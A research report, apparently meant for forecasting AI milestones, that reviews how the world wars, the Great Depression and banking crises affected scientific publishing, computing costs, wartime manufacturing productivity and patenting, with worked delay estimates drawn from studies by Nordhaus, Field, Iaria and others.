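Zivot and Andrews (1990), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, also objected that Perron had treated the break dates of 1929 and 1973 as given. They let the data choose the date and adjusted the test to account for that search. The case against a unit root became weaker for many of the series but stronger for several others, including real GNP and industrial production. The results therefore still supported a broken trend for some important measures, but as a general rule it looked less secure than it had in Perron's paper.

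A forecaster is safest taking the date from the history of the event, such as the day a war began, and including every event of that kind. Choosing only wars or crashes that were followed by a visible bend in the graph brings back the same bias, even if each date is beyond dispute.

Consecutive years also resemble each other, so fifty years of data contain much less information than fifty independent measurements. Bornmann and colleagues set this problem aside because their lines explained more than 99% of the variation. Almost any smooth curve fitted to a steadily rising total will explain that much, so the close fit is not a good reason to trust the exact break dates.

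### Annual and cumulative counts

Bornmann and colleagues also fitted their lines to cumulative counts, meaning the total number of papers published up to a given year. These counts are smooth and convenient, but they hide disruptions.

Suppose the world has 2,500 papers and will publish 100 next year, with both numbers growing at 4% a year. A war then halves the number published each year for five years. The cumulative total can't fall, because it still includes all the earlier papers. It keeps growing at about 2% a year, and when the war ends it is only 9% below its old path.

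The total at the end of the war is the same whether output then recovers or stays at half its old path for good:

| Total number of papers | No war | Annual output recovers at once | Annual output stays at half its old path |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the war | 3,042 | 2,771 (9% lower) | 2,771 (9% lower) |
| Ten years later | 4,502 | 4,232 (6% lower) | 3,501 (22% lower) |

If yearly research output permanently halves, the cumulative total is still less than a quarter below what it would have been ten years later. Bornmann and colleagues found that adding a separate segment for the Second World War barely improved the fit for all publications combined. Because the data are cumulative, this is only weak evidence that the war did little damage.

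Cumulative counts are still the right choice when a milestone depends on a stock that builds up over time, such as all published knowledge. Even a temporary dip then causes some delay. In the example with a full recovery, the stock is about 2.4 years behind schedule when the war ends and 1.6 years behind ten years later.

### Comparing harder-hit and less-hit places

A single trend line can't show that the disruption caused the break, because something else may have happened in the same year. Researchers often deal with this by comparing places or firms that the disruption hit hard with others that it mostly spared. If both groups had been growing at similar rates beforehand, the less-hit group's growth is an estimate of how the other group would have grown without the disruption, and anything that affected both equally cancels out.

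In *Regional Financial Crises*, Hoon, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied output in American states after local banking crises, using data from 1863 to 2022. They counted a state as in crisis if, around a year when historians list a crisis somewhere in the country, its banks lost deposits or other funding and at least one failed. This gave them 1,565 state-level episodes, compared with seven nationwide crises. A year after a local crisis, the state's output was about 4% lower. When they compared states within the same year, which removes shocks common to the whole country, the loss was about 2.4%.

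The comparison works only if the harder-hit places would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest. That is doubtful where a state's banks failed because its economy was already shrinking. A better test uses damage unrelated to an area's prospects, such as damage from a bomb that missed its target.

Even a sound comparison measures a difference between places, and the world's total loss may be larger or smaller. Suppose two regions each produce 100 units of research, and a war cuts the output of one to 80. The effect on the total depends on what happens in the other:

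| What happens in the less-hit region | Its output | Gap between the regions | Fall in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortages spread to it | 90 | 10 | 15% |
| Nothing | 100 | 20 | 10% |
| Half of the lost work moves there | 110 | 30 | 5% |
| All of the lost work moves there | 120 | 40 | None |

The gap between local and global losses is widest when refugee scientists continue their work elsewhere and the world as a whole loses nothing. It is narrowest when the damage spreads, as Hoon and colleagues found it did in financial crises. Even after allowing for a state's own banking problems, they found that its output fell when its neighbours were in trouble.

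AI milestones usually depend on what the leading laboratories can do, wherever they are, so a forecaster needs to know how much a disruption reduced work worldwide. Local comparisons can show that a disruption does damage and help explain how. To estimate the global delay from them, the forecaster also needs to know how much work moved elsewhere and how much harm reached every place at once.

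## What the world wars did to scientific research

The number of scientific papers published each year fell below its usual growth trend twice in the twentieth century, around 1915 and around 1940. *A Century of Science* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2017), which counted 89 million papers published between 1900 and 2015, describes exponential growth apart from those two interruptions, with output doubling about every 12 years. Forecasters need to know whether science returned to its earlier growth path afterwards, and the main long-run studies seem to disagree.

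### Seventy slow years

The average growth of 4.10% a year that Bornmann and colleagues found for the total number of papers, using four publication databases, conceals very different rates in different periods:

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1809 to 1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881 to 1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| After 1952 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

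Their abstract gives five periods, with the Second World War as the extra one, but adding it barely improves the fit (the score, where lower is better, falls from −549.85 to −549.89).

The slow period from 1881 to 1952 includes both world wars, but they don't explain why it began, because it started about 33 years before the first war. The supplementary tables by Bornmann and colleagues give the 1881 date a standard error of about five and a half years, so even a generous margin puts it well before 1914. They also mention two economic depressions in the period, one of which started in 1873, but they did not test whether the wars or the depressions caused the slowdown.

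### A dip and a full return

Other researchers have studied the wars by counting references. They take the papers published in a recent period and count how many of the works those papers cite date from each earlier year. If few of the cited works date from 1943, scientists probably published little of lasting use that year.

Anthony van Raan did this in 2000 and found a dip in each war. Bornmann and Mutz (2015) quote his description of an "astonishing 'recovery'" after both, to roughly the level expected from the prewar trend, so each counts as a temporary dip in this report's terms.

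Derek de Solla Price, a pioneer in measuring the growth of science, had earlier studied the references in a 1961 citation index. When he extended the trend from before the First World War, the years from about 1920 to 1935 formed a "hill" above it, which would mean that science did more than recover from the war. In van Raan's data, which came from papers published in 1998, the hill had almost disappeared.

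The publication dates of the citing papers might explain some of the difference. Scientists gradually stop citing old work, and a paper from 1925 was 36 years old in 1961 but 73 years old in 1998. Reference counts can therefore show a large dip, but they don't reliably show whether output afterwards was slightly above or below its earlier trend.

Bornmann and Mutz used 755 million references from papers published between 1980 and 2012, and their results are closer to Price's. In their series, growth speeds up to about 8% a year between the wars, and they call the Second World War "only a temporary low point". They accept that 8% is probably too high, because their count misses older papers that people had stopped citing.

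### How both can be true

Science could have recovered fully from both world wars and still have grown slowly on average from 1881 to 1952, because its growth was already slow before 1914. Even if it returned to that earlier trend after each war, the average for the whole period would be low.

Temporary dips also have too little effect on a cumulative total to explain the slowdown. Suppose the number of papers had grown at the postwar rate of 5.08% a year since 1881, except that the wars halved output in 1915–1918 and 1940–1945, and that output recovered at once each time. The total at the end of 1952 would have been about 11% lower than without the wars, and average growth since 1881 would have been about 4.9% a year, compared with the actual 3.78%. Either something else slowed science down, or the wars did lasting damage on top of a slowdown that had already begun. The reference counts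 fit the first explanation better.

The effect of the Second World War is clearer in Britain's publication record. Bornmann and colleagues estimate that the total number of British papers grew by 3.7% a year from 1844 to 1927, 5.3% until 1940, 2.6% until 1948 and 6.8% until 1959, and faster after that. Eight years of growth at about half the prewar rate put the total about four years behind its prewar trend. At the faster postwar rates, it would have caught up by about 1961.

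That calculation extends the 5.3% trend, which had lasted only 13 years when the war began. Compared with an extension of the 3.7% trend from before 1927, the British total in 1948 was still about 13% *above* trend, because the gains of the 1930s outweighed the wartime losses. The First World War doesn't appear as a separate period in the British figures, though a four-year dip could easily fail to show in a cumulative total.

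The estimates for narrower subjects need more caution. For the physical and technical sciences worldwide, Bornmann and colleagues find a separate period from 1936 to 1943 in which the cumulative number of publications shrinks by almost 3% a year, which is impossible because a cumulative total cannot shrink. The estimate is not statistically different from zero, but even zero growth would mean that scientists in these fields published nothing for seven years.

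### Cutting scientists off from each other

The First World War damaged research partly by stopping scientists from reading each other's work. Scientists in Britain, France and the United States lost contact with their colleagues in Germany, who had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry before the war. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures this loss of contact and its consequences.

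According to the arrival dates that Harvard's librarians stamped on journal issues, a German chemistry journal took 26 days to reach Harvard before the First World War, about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 in 1923. The delivery time for the British journal *Nature* rose only from 10 days to 27. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. Allied scientists then boycotted colleagues from Germany and its former allies until 1926.

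Scientists on each side were soon citing the other side's recent work about 85% less, relative to research from home. They kept citing the enemy's prewar papers much as before, which suggests that hostility wasn't the cause. Iaria and colleagues conclude that most of them didn't know about the new research.

The study tested whether this mattered by following 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914 and counting their papers in 160 leading journals from 1905 to 1930. It compared fields that had depended on the best research from the enemy side with those that had depended on the best research from home. American biochemists, for example, had relied heavily on German research. Before the war, 32% of their references to leading research were to work from the enemy side, compared with 6% for American biologists.

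The estimates imply that biochemists' yearly output fell by 33% relative to biologists'. For Italian physicists, among the most dependent on research from enemy countries, the implied loss was 55% relative to a field that used only leading research from its own country. Before 1914, the dependent fields had been gaining on the others, so an existing decline can't explain the result. The gap had not closed by 1930, although by 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as fast as before the war.

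Iaria and colleagues checked several other explanations. They collected more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists in the dependent fields had not died at a higher rate. Their results changed little when they left out chemists, many of whom worked on poison gas, or when they counted only papers in journals from a scientist's own side, to account for editors who rejected papers by enemy scientists.

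These percentages are differences between fields, so they leave out the fall in average output across the whole sample during the war and the boycott. Output in an exposed field therefore probably fell by more than 33% in total, though the fall across science as a whole could have been much smaller.

### Losing people and losing buildings

After 1933 the Nazi government dismissed scientists from their university posts, most of them because they were Jewish. During the Second World War, Allied bombing destroyed university buildings. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used these two events to compare the effects of losing people and losing facilities on German and Austrian science departments. Neither the dismissals nor the bombing was a response to a decline in a department's research.

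Waldinger found that losing 10% of a department's scientists lowered its output by about 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10% of its facilities lowered it by about 0.05. A standard deviation is a measure of how much output typically varies.

The effects differed even more in duration. In an earlier version of *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2012), bombed departments had recovered by 1961, while departments that lost scientists were still behind in 1980, when the data end. One reason is that these departments went on to hire weaker scientists. The damage was especially large when a department lost its stars, because leading scientists attract other good ones, as the published version explains.

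The comparison leaves out any work that dismissed scientists later did abroad. Bombing had a small effect, but it may have a larger one today, since much research now depends on far more expensive equipment.

### What paper counts miss

Governments kept much wartime research secret. Bornmann and colleagues suggest that research may have continued "with even more vigor" during the wars while scientists published less of it, and that some of it led to discoveries afterwards. If so, paper counts exaggerate any wartime fall in research. They could also exaggerate the recovery, because some papers published just after a war would report work done during it.

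Counting papers can also understate the damage, because a routine paper and a breakthrough each count as one. Iaria and colleagues identified the papers most likely to have earned their authors a Nobel nomination. Before the war, a scientist in a field that relied on foreign research had roughly a one in a thousand chance of publishing such a paper in any year. The estimated fall after 1914 for a field like American biochemistry was about as large, which would have almost eliminated that chance. The sample had only 234 nominees, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the estimate suggests a greater loss of important work than of papers in general.

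The estimated loss of output in fields that had depended on leading foreign research is about twice as large when "leading" means the most cited 1% of papers as when it means the top 3%. The more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the less productive half, but they did not consistently lose a larger percentage of their output.

Some of the damage reached technology much later. Iaria and colleagues listed words that scientists introduced in paper titles, then searched for them in American patents granted 15 to 30 years afterwards. For example, "magnetron" first appeared in their sample of journals in 1923, and the device it names later greatly improved radar. Scientists cut off from leading foreign research introduced fewer words that inventors later used. A forecaster who looked only at patents from the 1920s would have missed this effect.

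### How long a delay the wars caused

The formulas in the previous section convert these results into delays. The second row uses the hypothetical halving of output described above, and the last row assumes that a field's loss is permanent and that its output normally doubles every 12 years.

| Case | Delay |
|---|---|
| World output each year, if van Raan is right | None after the recovery |
| World total of papers, if the wars halved yearly output | 2.3 years in 1952, about a month by 2018 |
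| World total of papers, growing at 3.78% instead of 5.08% from 1881 to 1952 | 18 years |
| British total of papers, against the 1927–1940 trend | 4 years in 1948, none by about 1961 |
| A field that loses 33% of its yearly output | 7 years |

The 18-year figure overstates the wars' effect, since the slowdown started long before them. For a milestone that depends on science worldwide, the other rows suggest a delay of a few years at most, shrinking with time after the war. Those wars left universities intact in the United States, which was already a major scientific power. A war that damaged research in every leading country at once could cause a longer delay.

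A milestone that depends on one field, or on research from one foreign country, could be delayed longer. The seven-year figure assumes nobody made up the lost work. Iaria and colleagues followed only people who already had university posts in 1914, so a field that trained new scientists quickly would have lost less time. Waldinger's results suggest that equally good replacements can be hard to find. To convert those results into years, we would need to know how large a standard deviation was compared with a department's normal growth.

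## What the world wars did to industry and computing

Both world wars interrupted the growth of scientific publishing, but progress in computing sped up sharply during the Second World War and stayed faster for at least sixty years. American factories learned to build aircraft and ships at rapidly falling cost, but the government stopped the production of cars and television sets to free materials for this work.

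### Computing before and after 1944

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared 253 devices, from early mechanical calculators to modern supercomputers. He measured each machine's computing power relative to a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds. He then calculated the inflation-adjusted cost of a unit of computing power.

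Between the skilled clerk of the nineteenth century and the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s, computing improved perhaps tenfold. The median device from 1900 to 1939 had a power of about 18. For the 1940s, the median was about 1,700. The change in cost is just as abrupt:

| Period | Fall in the cost of computing power per year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | More than a century |
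| 1945 to 1955 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955 to 1965 | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965 to 1975 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975 to 1985 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985 to 1995 | 74% | 11 months |
| After 1995 | 61% | 1.1 years |

These are logarithmic rates, like the slope g in the formulas for delay. The average since 1945 is 45% a year. Nordhaus's earlier working paper, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), gives 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, but that seems to be an ordinary compound rate, which would make the pace almost the same. The most likely date for the break is 1944, though the data can't distinguish that year from its neighbours.

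In this report's terms, the break is a very large slope change. A simpler comparison of period averages puts gains before the 1940s at around 3% a year. At the later rate of 45% a year, progress that would have taken thirty years at the old rate took about two. A forecaster who extended the old trend in 1939 would have predicted later advances decades too late.

By contrast, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil sees no effect of the Great Depression or either world war on computation per dollar. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he describes a "smooth progression for 110 years" that began with the machines used for the 1890 American census.

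Kurzweil allows for gradual acceleration, from a doubling every three years early in the twentieth century to one every two years by the middle. Doubling every three years means a thousandfold gain in thirty years, but in Nordhaus's data the cost of computing power fell by only about 37% between the late nineteenth century and the period from 1900 to 1939. The pace of improvement also varied after the war, falling by about 40% after 1975 and then more than tripling.

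Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* gives a later version of the claim, that growth has been "smooth and steady for the past 85 years". That series starts in 1939, so it can't show whether the war changed the prewar trend.

Kurzweil is right that neither war produced a visible dip, but a dip would be very hard to see. Nordhaus found price and performance data that seemed reasonably reliable for only 12 technologies from before 1940, and estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three. Nordhaus's chart of computing power also hides small losses because it covers fifteen factors of ten. If growth of 3% a year had stopped completely for four years, the line would have ended up lower by about a third of 1% of the chart's height. The break in the 1940s is too large to be explained by a factor-of-three error, so the data do rule out a smooth curve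 through that decade, but they can't show whether the First World War or the Depression slowed computing down.

### Did the war cause the break?

The break came just as electronics replaced mechanical parts. Relays (electrically operated switches) first appear in the machines in Nordhaus's data in 1939, and vacuum tubes in 1942. ENIAC, which Nordhaus calls the first electronic automatic computer, dates from 1946. The war may have produced these machines, or engineers may have been about to build them anyway.

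Governments at war had uses for fast calculation, and Nordhaus lists ballistic trajectories and atomic weapons design among the early tasks. But the rapid growth lasted sixty years, and transistors and microprocessors sustained it long after the six-year war ended, so the war can't fully explain the steeper trend.

The war could, however, have made the steeper trend start sooner. Suppose electronic computers would have arrived five years later without it. Every later milestone in computing would then also have come five years later, and a given amount of computing power would have cost about nine times as much in 1955. That would be a large effect, but far smaller than the whole difference between the old trend and the new one.

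The price data can't show whether the true figure is five years, one, or zero, because there was only one history of computing and no unaffected country to compare it with. The break is good evidence that a technology can accelerate during a world war, but much weaker evidence that the war caused the acceleration.

### Learning from wartime production

Factories offer better evidence on cause and effect because there were so many of them. Economists have known since the 1930s that the cost of making a product tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. They call this the experience curve or Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, who observed it in aircraft manufacturing. If experience causes the fall in cost, a war that multiplies orders should make costs fall faster.

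The claim is hard to test in peacetime. Falling prices attract buyers, so low costs may cause high production rather than result from it. Costs might also fall over time simply because engineers elsewhere make useful discoveries. When production grows by a steady percentage, the logarithm of cumulative production rises in a straight line over time, so no statistical method can separate the effect of production from the effect of time.

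*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses the Second World War to test whether producing more lowers costs. American military orders depended mainly on needs at the front and rose and fell abruptly. Ford, for example, began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut output drastically by the following spring. Labour hours per vehicle kept falling after production dropped, which suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the current rate of output.

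The researchers fitted this equation to three sets of data:

ln(cost) = constant − a·t − b·ln(cumulative production)

Here a is the fall in cost that comes with time alone, and b measures the effect of experience. The last column of the table gives the share of the average fall in cost attributed to time.

| Data | Size | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Share due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
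| Labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 152 monthly series | 14% | 33% |
| Cost per unit of military products | 523 products, two dates each | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by branch of the War Department | 7 monthly series | 7% | 54% |

The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that time and experience contributed in "roughly similar proportions". The split is less certain than this suggests. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappears if each branch can have its own time trend, although the margin of error is wide. In the labour data, hours per unit fell by about 2% a month through time alone, far faster than normal peacetime progress, so "time" probably includes some effects of the war, such as new machinery.

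If the split were equal, a war that doubled the rate at which experience accumulates would make costs fall one and a half times as fast, and four years of this would bring a cost milestone forward by two years. A war that stopped production entirely would halve the rate at which costs fall, and four years of this would delay the milestone by two years. Both results assume that experience goes back to growing at its old rate afterwards. The second also assumes that engineers keep improving the product while production is stopped.

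Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, studied how 61 American aircraft plants making 83 models met the surge in orders. Older research had found that plants with more experience were more productive, but Ilzetzki shows that those plants had already been more productive in the months before they gained the experience. They gained it because the government ordered from plants that could deliver.

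To get around this, Ilzetzki used changes in military strategy. Britain needed fighters in 1940 and 1941, the attack on Pearl Harbor raised demand for bombers, and later campaigns in the Pacific and Italy needed transport aircraft. When other factories built more bombers, a bomber plant could expect more orders whether or not it was efficient. Each 1% increase in demand from these shifts raised productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. The gain was 60% to 100% larger in plants that were already using their buildings and workers intensively when the war began.

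Plants short of capacity had the strongest reason to find better methods. They sent more work to subcontractors and limited absenteeism better. They also seem to have been quicker to replace near-handmade production with production lines. From the start of 1942, the industry's monthly output of aircraft rose about 3.5-fold, while hours worked and floor space rose only about 2.5-fold. The typical plant's working hours fell in 1943 as productivity rose, so plants were not simply running their equipment harder.

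Ilzetzki's estimates compare production lines with one another and become too imprecise after about a year to show how long the gains lasted. Patents do point to a longer effect, because plants that built many aircraft in the war took out more of them in the following decade, but only if the plants had been short of capacity.

### Wartime research contracts

The American government also paid directly for research. Its Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, according to NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020), which summarises work by the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat. Patenting surged during the war, and some of the places that received contracts became lasting centres of innovation. ITIF's later summary, *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation*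 (2023), reports that in the 2023 version of Gross and Sampat's work, the effects on patenting last through the 1970s.

Axios' *The long-term gains of Big Science* (2020) reports some results from the first version of their paper. Relative to prewar levels, American patenting in 1970 was more than 50% higher than British or French patenting. Counties where the wartime office had produced more electronics patents later gained more electronics manufacturing jobs.

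The international comparison probably overstates what the contracts achieved. Germany bombed Britain and occupied France, so part of the gap may reflect damage to those countries rather than progress in the United States. The county results, like all local comparisons, may include relocation as well as new growth, because a research centre that grows around Boston may draw its engineers from elsewhere. Still, wartime relocation alone would be a poor explanation for a boost that lasted three decades after the contracts ended.

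### The case that little of it lasted

The economic historian Alexander Field argues that wartime production did almost nothing for American industry after the war. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, Field (2025) calculates that total factor productivity (output relative to the combined input of labour and capital) in manufacturing rose by 3.05% a year between 1929 and 1941, then fell by 1.40% a year between 1941 and 1948.

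*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) compares those two years because both were essentially peacetime years. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the United States had spent barely 5% of what it would spend on defence from 1940 until peace returned. The wartime figures show an even steeper fall in productivity, 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945, but they are less reliable because the government controlled prices and bought weapons that had no ordinary market.

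Productivity fell even while the cost of each weapon was falling, partly because factories had to switch to new models. Field illustrates this with an imagined economy that makes only heavy bombers. Workers build B-24s more and more cheaply, then the factory stops, replaces its tools and starts on B-29s, which are very expensive at first. An observer would see falling costs at almost any moment, yet the factory might be no more efficient at the end than at the beginning. B-29s cost about three times as much as B-24s on average, so whether efficiency rose depends on whether one B-29 was worth three B-24s. Shortages also lowered productivity, as manufacturers hoarded materials and production lines stopped and started.

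Most of the learning was also specific to products that the country soon stopped making. In *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, Field (2018) lists 21 aircraft with production runs above 5,000. Companies had designed all of them before the United States entered the war and stopped making most of them by the end of 1945. Transport equipment other than cars rose from 2.2% of manufacturing output in 1941 to 20.7% in 1944, then fell back to 2.7% by 1948. Robert Gordon, another economic historian, believes the gains were permanent because people don't forget what they have learned, but Field replies that they had little further use for that knowledge.

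Field assumes that without the war, manufacturing productivity would have kept growing at 3.05% a year. On that assumption, by 1948 it was 27% below trend, or about ten years behind. This is a generous estimate of peacetime growth, because the 1930s were an unusually good decade for productivity. If productivity would instead have grown at 1.49% a year, the rate manufacturing achieved from 1949 to 1973, the shortfall is 18%, but at that slower rate it equals nearly 14 years of growth.

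The size of the fall also depends on what counts as capital. Field's 2018 paper included only privately owned plant and equipment and found a fall of 0.55% a year. Adding government-funded factories increases the fall to 1.40%. Many of those factories contained specialised tools that were useless after the war, so it is debatable how far they count as an input in 1948. Output per hour of labour, which doesn't depend on how capital is measured, hardly grew over the seven years.

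Field's result applies only to manufacturing. Productivity in private business outside farming rose by 1.29% a year over the same period. Most of the increase came from shops, wholesalers, railways and utilities, which had to manage with little new equipment during the war.

Field's findings are compatible with most of the others. Lafond and colleagues and Ilzetzki measured how efficiently factories made particular weapons during the war, while Field measured what manufacturing as a whole could do three years after it. Gross and Sampat studied research, which can be useful long after a particular weapon is obsolete. The conflict is over whether production experience carried over into civilian industry, and Field has the more direct evidence on that question. A 1946 government study that Field cites offers some support from the First World War too. It found that output per worker-hour in American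 manufacturing was lower in 1919 than in 1914.

### Which technologies gained and which lost

Technologies generally advanced when governments wanted them for the war and fell behind when governments wanted their materials, factories and engineers for something else. Carmakers used 18% of America's steel and 80% of its rubber in 1939. The government halted passenger car production from February 1942 until October 1945.

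| Technology | What the American government did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic computing | Used it for weapons design and ballistics | Much faster growth from about 1944, though perhaps not because of the war |
| Military aircraft | Ordered some 300,000 from 1940 to 1945 | Rapidly falling costs, then an end to most production |
| Piston aircraft engines | Bought them in vast numbers | Little technical improvement after 1940 |
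| Passenger cars | Stopped production | No design work on new models for thirty months |
| Television sets | Banned production | Large-scale adoption at least six years late, by Field's estimate |

Large orders aren't enough to improve a technology. Factories made hundreds of thousands of piston aircraft engines during the Second World War, but engineers had moved on to jets, so the money increased production without improving the engines. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether a government at war would pay for research on a technology or only for more copies of what already exists.

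Broad categories can also mislead, because a government may support one use of a technology and block another. Wartime contracts paid for electronics research that American companies built on for decades. But the US government also banned companies from making television sets, an electronic product shown at the New York World's Fair in 1939, from April 1942 to August 1945.

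## What financial crises and funding cuts did to innovation

Wars shift resources from some technologies to others, while financial crises mostly take money away. The Great Depression, which began in the United States in 1929, is the largest test of whether this slows invention. Patent applications fell by more than a third in four years, yet Alexander Field argues that the 1930s were the most technologically progressive decade of the century.

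### Who stopped patenting

The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office's *U.S. Patent Activity* (2008) lists 89,752 applications for patents on inventions in 1929 and 56,558 in 1933, a fall of 37%. Applications partly recovered in the late 1930s, then fell again, and in 1941 they were more than 40% below the 1929 figure for the first time. They did not exceed the 1929 figure until 1965.

This does not show that the Depression caused a 36-year delay. Applications were lowest in 1943, when the war had cut them to about half their 1929 level. They had also hardly grown during the 1920s, from 87,467 in 1921, so the crisis did not interrupt a strong upward trend. Patents *granted* are even more misleading about the timing. They rose by 18% between 1929 and 1932, presumably because examiners were still working through applications from before the crisis.

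The decline came almost entirely from people who invented on their own account. Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2022), in *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*, separated patents that belonged to American companies from those that belonged to individuals:

| Patents | 1920s | 1930s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent inventors | 227,000 | 133,000 | −41% |
| Companies | 156,000 | 172,000 | +10% |
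| Both | 383,000 | 305,000 | −20% |

Independent inventors produced most American patents before 1930, and later inventors cited their work about as often as company patents. So the fall in patents was probably a real loss of invention, unless the patents that disappeared were the less useful ones or the same people carried on inventing inside companies. There is some evidence for both possibilities.

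### Field's case for the 1930s

Field (2003), in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, relies on total factor productivity, the measure behind his argument about wartime manufacturing. Its growth is whatever remains of output growth after subtracting the growth of labour and capital, each weighted by its share of income:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

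Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 2% and hours worked by 1%, and capital earns 23% of income. Growth in capital and hours accounts for 1.23 percentage points of output growth, and productivity growth is the other 1.77. This remainder, which economists often treat as technical progress, also includes anything else that gets more output from the same inputs, such as better management or a new public road.

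The choice of years greatly affects measured productivity growth, because productivity falls in a slump, when firms keep idle machines and underused staff, and rises in the recovery even if nobody invents anything. Field therefore compares years when the economy was near full capacity. John Kendrick, who compiled the data, had measured from 1929 to 1937 and found growth of 1.6% a year, slower than in the 1920s. But unemployment was still 14.3% in 1937, so Field measures to 1941, when unemployment was 9.9% and war production was just beginning.

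| Period | Productivity growth per year, private economy |
|---|---|
| 1919 to 1929 | 1.97% |
| 1929 to 1941 | 2.27% |
| 1941 to 1948 | 1.51% |

At 2.27% a year, the economy could produce 31% more in 1941 than in 1929 from the same labour and capital.

Field supports this with evidence on research. American companies founded an average of 73 research laboratories a year between 1929 and 1936, compared with 66 a year between 1919 and 1928. Manufacturers employed 10,918 research staff in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. Three separate historical lists of important innovations peak in the 1930s. DuPont's chemists produced nylon and Teflon, and the DC-3 airliner entered service in 1936.

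The gains also extended well beyond the laboratories. Annual productivity growth rose from 2.51% in the 1920s to 5.55% in electric utilities, and from 1.63% to 2.91% on the railways, even though the railways' capital stock was shrinking.

Field argues that progress in chemicals, aviation, electrical machinery and long-distance communication was largely independent of the Depression, and that its timing was partly luck. The railways are the main exception, because the shortage of finance pushed managers to get more out of the track and trains they already had. Forecasters can therefore use the 1930s as evidence that a strong wave of research can continue through a depression, but not that depressions speed technology up.

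### How fast was productivity really growing?

*The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) argues that Kendrick's data understate how much better educated American workers were becoming. The share of Americans aged 14 to 17 enrolled in high school rose from 11% in 1900 to 68% in 1938. Kendrick allowed for workers moving into better-paid occupations, but not for a clerk or machinist in 1941 having more schooling than one in 1929. The extra output from that schooling was therefore included in the remainder and looked like technical progress.

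Bakker and colleagues adjusted for workers' education, age and sex, and improved the measure of capital. They estimate that productivity grew 1.86% a year from 1929 to 1941. Official figures calculated in a similar way are higher for 1948 to 1960 (1.98%) and 1960 to 1973 (2.21%), so the 1930s no longer rank first.

Field had meanwhile raised his own estimate of productivity growth outside farming from 2.31% to 2.78% a year. He argued that the economy was still below full capacity in 1941, and that productivity would have been 5.6% higher if unemployment had been as low as in 1948. Bakker and colleagues reject the adjustment. The unemployment figure he used counts people on government relief projects as unemployed, and without them the rate in 1941 was about 6%. Employers also raised manufacturing wages by 10.6% that year, which is very unlikely if they had plenty of spare workers to hire.

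Robert Gordon, who also disagreed with Field about the war, thinks even the standard estimates are too high. Companies that couldn't afford new machines probably kept old ones longer, so they had more capital than the official figures show. Bakker and colleagues calculate that Gordon's correction would lower estimated annual growth by another 0.18 percentage points, but they don't adopt it because nobody has direct evidence of how long companies kept their machines.

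The education correction is persuasive, and it probably means that Field's claim about the whole century is wrong, though *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (Field, 2026) still makes it. For a forecaster, how fast productivity grew matters more than how the period ranks. Even at 1.86% a year, productivity rose by 25% over the 12 years, and Bakker and colleagues find that it grew faster than in any earlier period they studied, back to 1899. Manufacturing is an exception, since its productivity grew much faster in the 1920s. None of the estimates shows that the worst financial crisis of the century stopped technical progress across the economy.

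### Harder-hit counties

National totals combine the effects of the crisis with those of other changes at the time. For example, technology was becoming more complex and expensive, which favoured large companies anyway. Babina and colleagues therefore compared American counties where at least one bank suspended business between 1930 and 1933 (about 71% of the total) with counties in the same state where none did.

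Independent patenting fell 13% more in the harder-hit counties than in other counties. The two groups had moved in parallel before 1930, and the gap lasted 70 years. In this report's terms, it was a permanent level loss, at least relative to the other counties.

Banks seldom lent to independent inventors, so banking crises must have hurt them indirectly. Inventors usually raised money from rich people nearby, and a banking crisis ruined or frightened these investors. Babina and colleagues studied the prospectuses of about a hundred young technology companies in Illinois from 1919 to 1924, and found that 66% of the early investors they could trace lived in the same city as the company's headquarters. Counties where farmland prices fell furthest also lost more independent patents, whereas high unemployment and falling retail sales did not predict a loss. This suggests that lack of capital did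 more harm than weak demand.

In the harder-hit counties, patenting by new companies fell by 3.4%, while patenting by large established ones rose by 6.4%. Among independent inventors, the young and those without an earlier patent lost the most, and the large companies' gains came disproportionately from the same kinds of inventors. An earlier version of the study, *Crisis Innovation*, concludes that inventors moved into companies and did not immediately leave the affected areas in large numbers.

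The quality of the remaining patents also partly made up for the drop in their number. Relative to those from other counties, independent patents from harder-hit counties received about as many citations in total as before, because most of the missing patents would have received few. In Cook County, which contains Chicago, independent patenting fell by 47% in the 1930s and company patenting by 9%, yet the county's patents from the 1930s received 34% more citations than those from the 1920s.

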